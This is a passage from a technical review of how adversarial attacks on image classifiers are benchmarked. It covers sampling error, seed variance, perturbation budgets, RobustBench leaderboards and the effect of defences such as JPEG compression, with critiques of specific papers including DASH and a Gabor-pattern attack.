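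Large tables also create a multiple-comparisons problem. Testing one new attack against seven rivals on seven models takes 49 tests, and if there were no real differences, two or three would probably still be significant at the 5% level. *ARMOR++* (2026), a paper about attacks on deepfake detectors, applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction to its 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which the 0.0043 above would narrowly miss. The next has to be below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. Where *ARMOR++* has no outcomes for individual images, it reports whether the intervals overlap and doesn't treat the comparison as formally tested.

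### What if another team draws other images?

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took seven undefended ImageNet models and kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven label correctly, about 38% of the set. They attacked every image on each model with PGD, CW and MI-FGSM (an iterated FGSM with momentum), then checked whether the adversarial images also fooled the other models. They computed the transfer success rate for each of 10,000 random draws of 1,000 images.

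These results are for adversarial examples computed on one vision transformer, ViT-L, and tested on a smaller one, ViT-B. The last column is calculated from the standard error, as explained below.

| Attack | Mean | Lowest and highest of 10,000 draws | Expected from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.2% | 61.7% to 74.0% | 61.6% to 72.8% |
| CW | 26.7% | 20.6% to 33.4% | 21.5% to 31.9% |
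| MI-FGSM | 84.6% | 80.1% to 89.2% | 80.3% to 88.9% |

Ozbulak and colleagues warn that random sampling can lead to conflicting results, but the 12-point spread is the gap between the lowest and highest of 10,000 draws, not the typical difference between two draws. For PGD, the standard error is √(0.672 × 0.328 / 1,000) = 1.48 points, or 1.45 after correcting for the finite pool of 19,025. The lowest and highest of 10,000 normally distributed values typically lie about 3.85 standard errors from the mean, which gives 67.2 ± 5.6.

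Sampling error therefore accounts for about 90% of the width of the range for PGD, 82% for CW and 94% for MI-FGSM. A team that draws 1,000 images has a 95% chance of getting a PGD result within 2.8 points of the mean. Two teams with separate draws can expect their results to differ by up to about 4 points.

The match is looser for some other pairs of models. CW examples from ViT-L had a range of 12.1 points on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, while the calculation gives 7.8. MI-FGSM examples from DenseNet-121 had a range of 5.0 points on VGG-16, while the calculation gives 6.9. The cause of these mismatches is unclear. If the outcome for each image is fixed, the spread between random draws depends only on the overall success rate, the number drawn and the size of the pool, so it makes no difference whether some images are much more fragile than others.

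Fragile images strongly affect the success rate when images aren't selected at random. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted images by how close the classifier's second-highest score was to its highest. PGD transferred from ViT-L to ViT-B 86.0% of the time in the tenth of images with the smallest gap, compared with 52.6% in the tenth with the largest. For CW, the figures were 56.9% and 12.3%. Sample size doesn't explain these differences, and drawing more images by the same biased rule would not remove them. This bias may also have inflated LLC's success rate in DEEPSEC, since a weak attack had already succeeded on all 134 of its images.

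So a random draw of 1,000 images is less risky than the paper's title suggests, but a rule for selecting images can change the result by tens of points. Authors should publish the list of images they used and run every attack in a table on the same ones.

### What if the same team runs the attack again?

Attacks such as PGD and Square Attack make random choices, so running one again on the same images can change the success rate. This variation is separate from the sampling error that comes from testing on a random sample of images.

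Suppose an attack always succeeds on 600 of 1,000 images, never succeeds on 200, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 200. The average success rate is 70%. Only the results on the last 200 images vary between runs, so the standard deviation between runs is √(200 × 0.25) / 1,000, or 0.7 points. The standard error for a new random set of 1,000 images is about twice as large, at 1.45 points. A paper that reports "± 0.7" after running the attack with several random seeds on one set of images therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

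Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated Square Attack with different random seeds on 1,000 images and found standard deviations much smaller than its lead over competing methods. This suggests that the lead isn't due to the attack's randomness, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of images.

Some random choices affect every image in a run, so testing on more images doesn't average out their effect. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trains one network to produce the changes for all images, so an unlucky training run presumably weakens the whole attack. Over repeated runs, accuracy under attack varied by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, three points on ImageNet and nearly five on a dataset of aircraft photos.

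Carlini's test of DEEPSEC's code is a more extreme case. He ran its FGSM implementation 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Sampling error for 1,000 images would be only about 1.5 points at that rate. Standard FGSM has no random step, so it should give the same result every time on the same model and images. Something must have changed between runs that affected many images at once, but Carlini doesn't identify it. With that much variation, two runs of the same attack could easily differ by 10 points. The DEEPSEC paper had no error bars, and Carlini concludes that many of the pairwise comparisons in its table would not be statistically significant.

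*ARMOR++* reports variation between images as an interval and variation between seeds as a standard deviation. It runs each method with three seeds, takes the majority outcome for each image, and computes the interval from the 713 images in one of its test sets. Treating the three runs as 2,139 independent trials would make the interval about 40% too narrow, because repeated attempts on the same image are not independent. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also uses three seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. Three runs can reveal a problem as large as DEEPSEC's, but they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

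Authors who run an attack several times must also choose whether to report the average run or the best result for each image. An attacker who can check the outcome would keep the best result. In the 700-image experiment, Shirian and colleagues raised the uncapped attack's success rate from 88.7% with one run to 92.4% by keeping the highest-loss candidate from five runs. The capped attack's rate rose from 92.7% to 94.4%, so its lead shrank from four percentage points to two.

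## What perturbation budget makes attacks comparable?

Even on a fixed set of images, an attack's success rate depends on its perturbation budget ε. No attack can succeed on a correctly classified image when ε is zero, and every competent attack should succeed when ε is large enough to replace the image with a different one. A success rate in a table is one point on the curve of success rate against ε.

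Two attacks can have curves that cross. Suppose they find adversarial examples for five images at these ℓ∞ distances, in steps of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Attack B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

At a budget of 4/255, A breaks three images and B breaks none. At 8/255, A still breaks three and B breaks all five. At 16/255, they tie. Reporting only one of these budgets could therefore make either attack look stronger, even with correct measurements.

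For a minimum-norm attack, the distances from one run are enough to draw the whole curve. For a fixed-budget attack, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used a binary search on each image to find the smallest ε at which the attack works. A search between 0 and 16/255 would first try 8/255, then 4/255 if that worked or 12/255 if it didn't. This assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. A perfect attack would, because a larger budget permits every smaller change too, but a real attack may not. For example, a longer FGSM step can jump over a narrow region where the model misclassifies the image.

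### Rankings that change with the budget

Dong and colleagues tested 15 attacks and 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They found that changing the budget or the number of iterations could change which of two defences was more robust against a given attack. They concluded that a single setting can hardly establish which defence is better, although earlier papers commonly relied on one.

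Their individual rankings are now mostly of historical interest. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences they tested, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant called TRADES, are 79th and 67th among the 99 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. Budget conventions have also changed. The three ImageNet models with robust training were designed for a budget of 16/255, four times what is usual today. One CIFAR-10 model was designed for only 2/255, so a test at 8/255 would give the attacker four times the intended budget.

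The general finding still holds for current models. A model's accuracy on unaltered images is its accuracy at ε = 0, so the leaderboard gives two points on each model's accuracy curve. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, labels 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the top entry. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, MixedNUTS drops to 70.08% and the top entry to 73.71%, so their curves must cross somewhere between ε = 0 and 8/255.

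The ranking of two attacks can also change with the perturbation budget. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with F-PGD, a version of PGD that works on the image's frequencies. Adversarial examples were computed on one robust CIFAR-100 model and tested on others. At 8/255, F-PGD had the higher average success rate, 46.0% to 44.4%. At 16/255, AutoAttack had the higher rate, 64.9% to 58.5%. The difference at 8/255 is small enough to be due to chance, but the same reversal occurred on robust ImageNet models between 4/255 and 8/255.

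Later benchmarks split over what to do about this. RobustBench fixes one budget per leaderboard, which makes ranking simple. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, call such budgets arbitrary and keep the curve, as does AttackBench with its area-based scores. They summarise the curve with the "half-distortion", the distance at which accuracy falls to half its starting value. On the models and attacks they examined, accuracy followed an exponential decay closely (average R² of 99%):

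η(D) = η(0) · e^(−λD), so D½ = ln 2 / λ

Here η(D) is the accuracy when the attacker may change the image by a distance D, and λ sets how fast accuracy falls. D is the root-mean-square change per value, on the 0–255 scale.

Two numbers per model are then enough to find where two curves cross. In Maho and colleagues' white-box test on ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 77.9% and a half-distortion of 0.10, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 60.8% and 2.56. The formula gives equal accuracies at a distance of about 0.04, and the ordinary model is better only below that. This distance corresponds to moving a couple of hundred of the image's 150,528 values by one step each.

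The half-distortion can also rank attacks on the same model, where a smaller value means a stronger attack. Maho and colleagues compared PGD, CW and a fast attack called BP on one undefended ImageNet model, choosing the best setting for each image. All three reached the same half-distortion with enough iterations. Any difference between them at one fixed setting would have come from the setting or the running time.

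But a summary like this hides the shape of the curve, and an attacker limited to 4/255 cares about the success rate at 4/255. The full curve, or at least the success rate at several budgets, is more useful for comparing attacks.

### What 8/255 and 4/255 permit

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. To see how large these changes can be in ℓ2 distance, suppose that an attack moves all n values by the full ε:

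‖δ‖₂ = √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√n

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the longest permitted change is 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. An ImageNet image at 224 × 224 has 150,528 values, which gives 4/255 × √150,528 = 6.09. The attacker on ImageNet may move each value half as far, yet the total change can be 3.5 times as long. Here are the same lengths for some other budgets:

| ℓ∞ budget | Longest ℓ2 change, CIFAR | Longest ℓ2 change, ImageNet (224 × 224) |
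|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.09 |
| 7/255 | 1.52 | 10.65 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 24.34 |
| 21/255 | 4.56 | 31.95 |

The ImageNet column is seven times the CIFAR column because the images are seven times as wide and high. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74, spread evenly, would let an attack on ImageNet change each pixel value by only about 1.1/255. A budget of 6.09, spread the same way, would let an attack on CIFAR change each value by 28/255.

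It may seem that one of these rules, equal ε or equal ℓ2, ought to make the datasets equally hard to attack. A simple linear classifier shows why neither does in general. Suppose that it has n weights, all of size m, and that the correct class leads by a score of g. The smallest changes that erase this lead are

ℓ∞: g / (mn)  ℓ2: g / (m√n)

If we enlarge a CIFAR image by copying every pixel into a 7 × 7 block, and divide each weight equally among the 49 copies, the classifier gives the same answers. Since n is 49 times larger and m is 49 times smaller, the smallest ℓ∞ change stays the same and the smallest ℓ2 change becomes 7 times larger. In this case, using the same ℓ∞ budget ε for both images is fair, while using the same ℓ2 budget makes the larger image much harder to break.

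But if the larger image contains real new detail, and the classifier uses all of it with weights only 7 times smaller, the smallest ℓ2 change that fools it stays the same and the smallest ℓ∞ change becomes 7 times smaller. An equal ℓ2 budget is then fair, and an equal ℓ∞ budget ε makes the larger image much easier to attack.

Real networks are not linear and probably lie somewhere between these two cases. The datasets also differ in more than resolution. So an attack that succeeds 80% of the time at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet isn't necessarily equally good on both. Researchers can still use the conventional budgets, as long as they compare attacks within a dataset.

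Even a stated ε can be ambiguous. Maho and colleagues warn that many papers measure the perturbation after rescaling the image for the network. Most networks take values from 0 to 1, but some take −1 to 1. On the second scale, a budget of 8/255 lets the attack change the original pixel values by only 4 out of 255, half of what was intended.

Maho and colleagues also object to attacks that output fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Rounding can't push an image over an ℓ∞ budget that is a whole number of pixel levels, because the original values are whole numbers too. But it can undo the misclassification, so authors should round the image before counting the attack as a success.

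### Budgets with different shapes

The changes allowed by an ℓ∞ budget form a cube with sides of length 2ε, while those allowed by an ℓ2 budget form a ball, and neither necessarily contains the other. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which RobustBench also uses for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change a single value by 127 steps, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only 8. However, the ℓ2 budget excludes the corners of the 8/255 cube, which are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the original image. An attack designed for one norm is therefore at a disadvantage in a test that uses the other. When Maho and colleagues compared four black-box attacks by ℓ2 distance, SurFree found much smaller changes than RayS, but RayS is designed to minimise ℓ∞ distance.

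Kouni and colleagues had to solve this problem for a more unusual shape. Their attack measures a change by how strongly it matches a set of Gabor patterns, which are waves that fade out away from a centre. It permits every change δ for which

δᵀMδ ≤ r²

where M is a matrix calculated from the patterns and r is the budget. These changes form an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. AutoAttack and F-PGD, the rivals in their comparison, have ordinary ℓ∞ budgets. To make the comparison fair, Kouni and colleagues chose r so that the ellipsoid has the same volume as the rivals' cube.

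The rule follows from two volume formulas. The one for the ellipsoid uses a standard approximation that is very accurate for large n:

cube: (2ε)ⁿ

ellipsoid: (2πe/n)^(n/2) · rⁿ / √(πn · det M)

Setting them equal and solving for r gives

r = ηε, where η = √(2n/(πe)) · (πn · det M)^(1/(2n))

If M is the identity matrix, the ellipsoid is a ball whose radius r is about 0.48 ε√n. For CIFAR images at ε = 8/255, the radius is 0.84, about half the distance from the cube's center to its corners. For ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the radius is 2.95.

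Equal volume does not make the changes equally visible, even for the ordinary ball. A radius of 0.84 lets the attacker move one value by 215 steps, which could turn a nearly black dot into a bright one. The cube of the same volume limits every value to 8 steps but allows a change of greater overall length, in the form of a faint pattern across the whole picture.

Stretching makes the problem much worse, because the ellipsoid's volume depends only on the product of its axis lengths. With 3,072 axes, one can become 100 times longer without changing the volume if all the others shrink by just 0.15%. An attack searches for the most damaging change and may need only a few long axes, so equal volume might be better suited to an attacker who picks changes at random.

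Kouni and colleagues' settings seem to produce very unequal axes. They build their patterns from a smooth bump as wide as the image. With their settings, each bump comes in only two versions, one plain and one with alternating signs. Stripes that repeat every four pixels match neither version, so they add almost nothing to δᵀMδ. If the shifted bumps wrap around at the image's edges, the formulas allow such stripes to be about 1,500 times as strong as a uniform brightening of the same CIFAR image. The actual changes also depend on the attack's step size and the valid range of pixel values, so we can't judge from this ratio how visible they are. However, a ratio this large means that matching the volume places little limit on the largest change.

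Here are the average success rates Kouni and colleagues measured when they tested the adversarial examples on models other than the one that produced them. The budget shown is for the two rival attacks, and the Gabor attack is matched to it by volume.

| Models | Budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undefended | 4/255 | 74.5 | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 8/255 | 75.4 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
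| ImageNet, robust | 4/255 | 63.4 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| ImageNet, robust | 8/255 | 63.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 8/255 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 16/255 | 96.9 | 89.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 8/255 | 85.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 16/255 | 83.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 |

The Gabor attack does best in every row, often by a wide margin. On the models used to generate the examples, it does about as well as AutoAttack, so its advantage is in transfer. Kouni and colleagues attribute this to the Gabor patterns, which they think exploit sensitivities that many networks share. They may be right, but a larger effective budget would also improve transfer, and volume matching can't rule out that the Gabor attack had one.

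The effect of doubling the budget gives some support to this second explanation. AutoAttack gained up to 20.5 points, while the Gabor attack's rate changed by at most 1.3 points. The Gabor attack's curve is already flat at these budgets, so something other than r must be limiting it, perhaps the step size. The comparison then matches a flat part of one curve with a steep part of another. On the robust CIFAR-100 models, the Gabor attack's lead over AutoAttack falls from 40.7 points to 18.9 when the budget doubles. Results at half or a quarter of the budget would show where the Gabor attack's curve starts to fall.

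Kouni and colleagues also present example images on which their attack has both the best success rate and the best SSIM. These images use budgets of 8/255 for ImageNet and 16/255 for CIFAR-100, twice those in their main table of success rates. Combining the SSIM values with the table's success rates would therefore mix two budgets. The larger budget could favour the Gabor attack, because AutoAttack's changes generally grow with ε, while the flat success rates leave it unclear whether the Gabor attack uses the extra budget at all.

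A better test would report the average SSIM, ℓ∞ distance and ℓ2 distance of the finished images at each budget for which it reports a success rate. Alternatively, it could compare success rates at a fixed SSIM.

### Three stages of 7/255

The total perturbation can also exceed the budget when attacks run one after another. In DASH, the learned mixture of older attacks, the ℓ∞ attacks have a budget of 7/255, but each stage starts from the previous stage's output. Three stages could therefore change a pixel value by up to 21/255, unless the code projects the result back to within 7/255 of the original image.

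Nafi and colleagues write that their weights keep the mixture within the original constraint. This is correct for a single stage of ℓ∞ attacks, since an average of values within 7 steps of the starting point is also within 7 steps, but averaging doesn't keep the total distance within 7 steps over several stages. The total would usually be below 21, because the attacks may change the image in different directions and the "None" entry doesn't change it at all. If "None" had a tenth of the weight in each stage, for example, the limit would be 18.9. But the pool also includes CW, which has no cap, so even 21/255 isn't a firm limit.

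The algorithm Nafi and colleagues print has no step that projects back to the original image, and the instructions on siege-research's code page don't mention one, though the code could still contain it. Nafi and colleagues' description of PGD is also ambiguous, because it limits the distance from the original image but then centres the permitted region on the altered one.

The success rates are more informative. On the CIFAR-10 model Cui2024, DASH succeeded on 99.80% of the images the model had classified correctly. If all those changes were within 7/255, the model's robust accuracy at 8/255 would be about 0.2%. RobustBench lists it as 67.73%. That figure is only an upper bound, so the two figures aren't strictly contradictory, but the leaderboard also records the best result of any known attack on each model. The largest improvement on AutoAttack among its 99 entries is 11.1 points, on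 an unusual defence from 2020. An improvement of more than 67 points on an ordinary adversarially trained model would be extraordinary.

It is far more likely that many of DASH's changes exceed 8/255. The repeated stages, CW, or both could be the cause. CW alone has the same 99.80% success rate on this model.

DASH aims for similarity to the original image rather than a small ℓ∞ distance, so exceeding 7/255 isn't necessarily a flaw. It matters when the same table includes attacks with a cap. Nafi and colleagues could clip the finished images to within 7/255 of the originals and measure success again, or run PGD and AutoAttack at 21/255 and see how much of DASH's lead remains. Either test would help separate the benefit of the mixture from that of a larger budget.

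### A check against the leaderboard

Readers can easily check a table's budget against public leaderboards. AutoAttack has fixed settings, so two teams that run it on the same model at the same ε should get nearly the same result. Readers can find the right leaderboard entries using the model names on siege-research's page. Choosing the right entry matters for Cui2024 because RobustBench has two CIFAR-10 models from that paper, and DASH's comparison uses the WideResNet-28-10.

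RobustBench reports accuracy over all images, while Nafi and colleagues calculate attack success only over images that the model labels correctly before the attack. For Cui2024, the leaderboard's error rate under attack is 100 − 67.73 = 32.27%. The attack success rate over correctly labeled images is 1 − 67.73/92.16, or 26.5%.

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Success rate this implies | AutoAttack in the DASH comparison |
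|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui2024 | 92.16 | 67.73 | 26.5 | 78.42 |
| Bartoldson2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 21.3 | 73.24 |

In the DASH comparison, AutoAttack's success rate on both models is about three times the rate implied by the leaderboard. At 7/255, the budget of the ℓ∞ attacks in DASH's pool, the expected rate would be slightly below 26.5%, so the gap would be even wider.

The gap between 26.5% and 78.42% is too large to be explained by sampling error, a mix-up with the other Cui model, or the choice of denominator. With 1,000 images, the margin of sampling error is about 2.7 points. The other Cui model's leaderboard figures imply a success rate of 33.1%. As for the denominator, even the count that includes images the model misclassified before the attack gives only 32.27%.

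Several possibilities remain:

- AutoAttack may have had a larger budget. Nafi and colleagues tried several settings for the rival attacks and reported the best results, and a larger ε generally gives a higher success rate. They give no ε for AutoAttack as a rival.
- It may have run under a different distance. AutoAttack also has an ℓ2 version, and a result from that version would have no direct relation to the 8/255 leaderboard.
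- The model may have behaved differently from the published one. This could happen if the code rescaled the images in a way that the network didn't expect, or left the network in its training mode.

In the same table, DI-FGSM succeeded on 51.64% of the images against Cui2024 and PI-FGSM++ on 55.76%, also well above 26.5%. These two FGSM descendants should not do twice as well as AutoAttack at the same budget, so the cause probably affects several rows and not just AutoAttack's.

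AutoAttack's SSIM is also 5.2 points lower on this CIFAR-10 model than on the CIFAR-100 model with the same label, while SSIM for the two attacks derived from FGSM is only 1.6 and 2.4 points lower. A larger AutoAttack budget on CIFAR-10 could explain this, but so could other differences between the models and images, and the evidence isn't enough to identify the cause.

Nafi and colleagues could find the cause of the 78% success rate by running AutoAttack once at 8/255 under ℓ∞ on their 1,000 images. It should succeed about 26.5% of the time, give or take 2.7 points. If it does, the model and the code are probably fine, and the higher rate came from the attack's settings. If it still succeeds 78% of the time, the problem is in how the model or the images were loaded, and every other row for that model needs checking too.

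## Which robust models and defences should the attacks face?

Even at a fixed budget, an attack's success rate depends heavily on the target model. Croce and colleagues maintain the RobustBench leaderboard and offer its models as a library, which has 29 ImageNet models designed to resist ℓ∞ changes. Their robust accuracy at 4/255 ranges from 25.32% for a ResNet-18 to 59.68% for a Swin-L, a kind of vision transformer. AutoAttack succeeds on 52% of the images that the ResNet-18 labels correctly before the attack, and on 24% for the Swin-L. The DASH comparison used that ResNet-18 as its only ImageNet model.

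### How RobustBench admits and tests models

Croce and colleagues accept a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. A model that rounds its input has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient-based attacks no direction to follow.
- It makes no random choices. A randomised model may label the same image differently on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
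- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

Models that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust. Submitters normally also have to publish a paper and share the trained weights, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. On an unusual network, k-winners-take-all, Square Attack lowered accuracy over ten points further than the gradient-based attacks had, which is suspicious because Square Attack uses less information about the model. When the maintainers ran it with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Anyone with a better attack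 can submit a result to the leaderboards.

These submissions show that there is little room left to improve on AutoAttack. Other attacks have beaten it by more than 0.13 points on only five of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, and all five have an unusual component. On the top CIFAR-100 model, the MALT attack lowered robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image out of 10,000.

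Croce and colleagues recommend testing attacks on many models. Researchers had tried so many attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model that the best two were only 0.03 points apart, and some attacks may have overfitted to that model.

### The leaderboards in 2026

These were the top three entries for each dataset in spring 2026, at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Robust accuracy is the lowest known figure.

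| Dataset | Entry | Architecture | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13 | 42.25 |
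| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 + WideResNet-70-16 | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| ImageNet | Xu2024 | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| ImageNet | Liu2023 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80 | 58.92 |

The scores of the two leading ImageNet models differ by only six of the 5,000 images RobustBench uses. The top model comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which pre-trains vision transformers on partly hidden adversarial images. The network learns to reconstruct the picture, and a penalty limits how much information its internal representation keeps about the adversarial image.

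The literature may contain stronger models than the library does. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer with about a billion parameters, over 11 points above the library's best.

On the RobustBench leaderboards, all of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries and nine of the top ten CIFAR-100 entries contain a Wide-ResNet. The top ten on ImageNet are all transformers, ConvNeXts (modern convolutional networks) or combinations of the two. The best Wide-ResNet in the library ranks 17th on ImageNet, with 48.94% robust accuracy. A team that picks strong models for all three datasets will therefore probably vary the architecture as well as the dataset.

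### How many independent tests are there?

The top ten CIFAR-10 entries come from seven papers. Two of the entries add a step called MeanSparse to another model in the top ten, and two others combine a robust Wide-ResNet with a second network. All ten get part of their robustness from 20 million to 300 million synthetic training images, either directly or through the model they build on.

Attacks can have very similar results on such closely related models. In the DASH comparison, each of the eight attacks' average success rates differed by less than two points between the CIFAR-100 models Cui2024 and Wang2023. On the CIFAR-10 models with the same labels, the differences were under 2.5 points, and the attacks ranked in the same order on both models. The second model in each pair added very little information about which attack is better.

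A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that one attack's lead over another varies between models with variance σ², and that the leads on any two models have correlation ρ. The average lead over m models then has variance

(1/m²) · [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

This is the variance we would get from a smaller number of independent models:

m_eff = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With six models and a correlation of 0.5, m_eff is 6/3.5, or about 1.7. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The 0.5 is only an example, since nobody seems to have measured this correlation for a typical set of models.

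Models from the same family can give different results. Bartoldson2024 and Cui2024 are both Wide-ResNets trained on synthetic images, but DiffPGD's average success rate was 23 points lower on Bartoldson2024, where it ranked sixth instead of fourth. Researchers should therefore check how similar the results are instead of assuming similarity from the architecture alone.

### Models that would add new information

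Testing attacks on transformers shows whether an attack's advantage depends on the target being a convolutional network. For the CIFAR datasets, the library includes robust XCiT transformers. The largest, XCiT-L12, has a robust accuracy of 57.58% on CIFAR-10 and 35.08% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, Singh, Croce and Hein found that the architecture also affects robustness to changes that a model wasn't trained for. When they replaced the layer that cuts the image into patches with a few convolutional layers, a ConvNeXt was the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but a vision transformer was the most robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The choice between these two models could therefore favour one kind of attack over another.

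Models trained for a different norm help in a similar way. An ℓ∞ model is trained to resist small changes to every pixel, so an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels may fool it easily. The library has 20 robust ℓ2 models for CIFAR-10, but none for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Some come in pairs, such as a ResNet-50 trained once for ℓ∞ and once for ℓ2, so researchers can change the norm and keep the architecture.

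A certified model comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter its label on certain images. One small CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard labels 44.73% of unaltered images correctly and 32.24% provably correctly at 8/255. No attack within that budget can succeed on more than 1 − 32.24/44.73 = 27.9% of the images the network initially gets right, and AutoAttack already succeeds on 27.0%. This leaves almost no room for ranking attacks, but the 27.9% limit helps check whether an attack stays within the budget. A reported success rate of 60% on the same images would mean that the attack exceeded 8/255 or that its code has a bug. Running DASH on this network would be a quick check of whether DASH's changes stay within the budget.

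Testing an attack on models that obscure their gradients shows how much it relies on gradients. MeanSparse, for example, blocks small variations in a network's internal values, which can mislead gradient-based attacks. To get around this, the maintainers used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forward but replaces the blocking step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

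| Original model | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Peng2023, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Wang2023, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse seems to add one to two points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but all three models do slightly worse than the originals under the adapted attack. If a new attack did badly on MeanSparse, we couldn't tell whether its search was weak or it lacked this adaptation.

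Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a new final layer to existing robust models and warned that this layer obscures gradients and makes the output jump abruptly. A standard evaluation would therefore overstate the defence's robustness. Wang also attacked several substitute models, including the original classifier, and combined the results with AutoAttack's. A comparison that includes such a defence needs to use the same substitute models for every attack.

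### Replaying an attack through a defence

Let f be the model, g a post-processing defence such as JPEG compression, and L the loss. There are two ways to test an attack against the combination:

replayed: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), then test f(g(x + δ))

adaptive: choose δ to maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y), then test f(g(x + δ))

A replayed (or oblivious) test uses an attack that does not account for the defence. Nafi and colleagues tested DASH this way, with weights learned on the model without the defence.

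JPEG compression shows how much it can matter whether an attack takes the defence into account. JPEG splits an image into patterns of various frequencies and rounds the strength of each one. Suppose one strength is 96 and JPEG rounds to the nearest multiple of 8. An attack that ignores JPEG might raise the strength to 99, which JPEG rounds back to 96, removing the change. An attack that takes JPEG into account could raise it to 101, which JPEG rounds to 104, enlarging the change from 5 to 8.

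Because of the rounding, an adaptive attack also needs a technique such as BPDA. A common choice is to apply the real compression in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, since a compressed image looks much like the original.

Most of the defences in the DASH comparison would therefore make a model ineligible for RobustBench. JPEG compression rounds values, and total variation minimisation (TVM) runs an optimisation loop. The defence in the "Ensemble" column combines both with a reduction in colour depth, which is also a form of rounding, and a filter that averages similar-looking parts of the image. Only the purifier, which is a neural network, might qualify.

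A defence can also cause errors. JPEG compression slightly raised DI-FGSM's success rate on the CIFAR-10 model Cui2024, from 51.64% to 52.71%, possibly because compression alone makes the model mislabel some images. Authors should include a row for unaltered images passed through each defence, to show how many errors the defence itself causes.

### Why CW loses success after JPEG

CW often succeeds before compression and fails after it. Here are its success rates in the DASH comparison, with AutoAttack's alongside:

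| Model | CW | CW after JPEG | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024, CIFAR-10 | 97.27 | 61.62 | 73.24 | 71.88 |
| Cui2024, CIFAR-10 | 99.80 | 67.68 | 78.42 | 77.34 |
| Salman2020, ImageNet | 98.50 | 88.40 | 94.90 | 94.30 |

CW leads on all three models before compression, and AutoAttack leads on all three afterward. The reason is probably that CW stops at the decision boundary, as Nafi and colleagues suggest. In its untargeted form, it minimises

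‖δ‖² + c · max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i, −κ)

where Z_i is the model's score for class i and y is the true class. Call the highest wrong score minus the true score the margin. CW aims for a margin of κ, which was zero here.

Suppose that JPEG compression adds normally distributed noise to the margin, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A misclassified image then stays misclassified 50% of the time if its margin was 0, 84% if it was 1, and 98% if it was 2. Real compression probably also pushes the margin back toward the true class, since it removes some of the adversarial detail.

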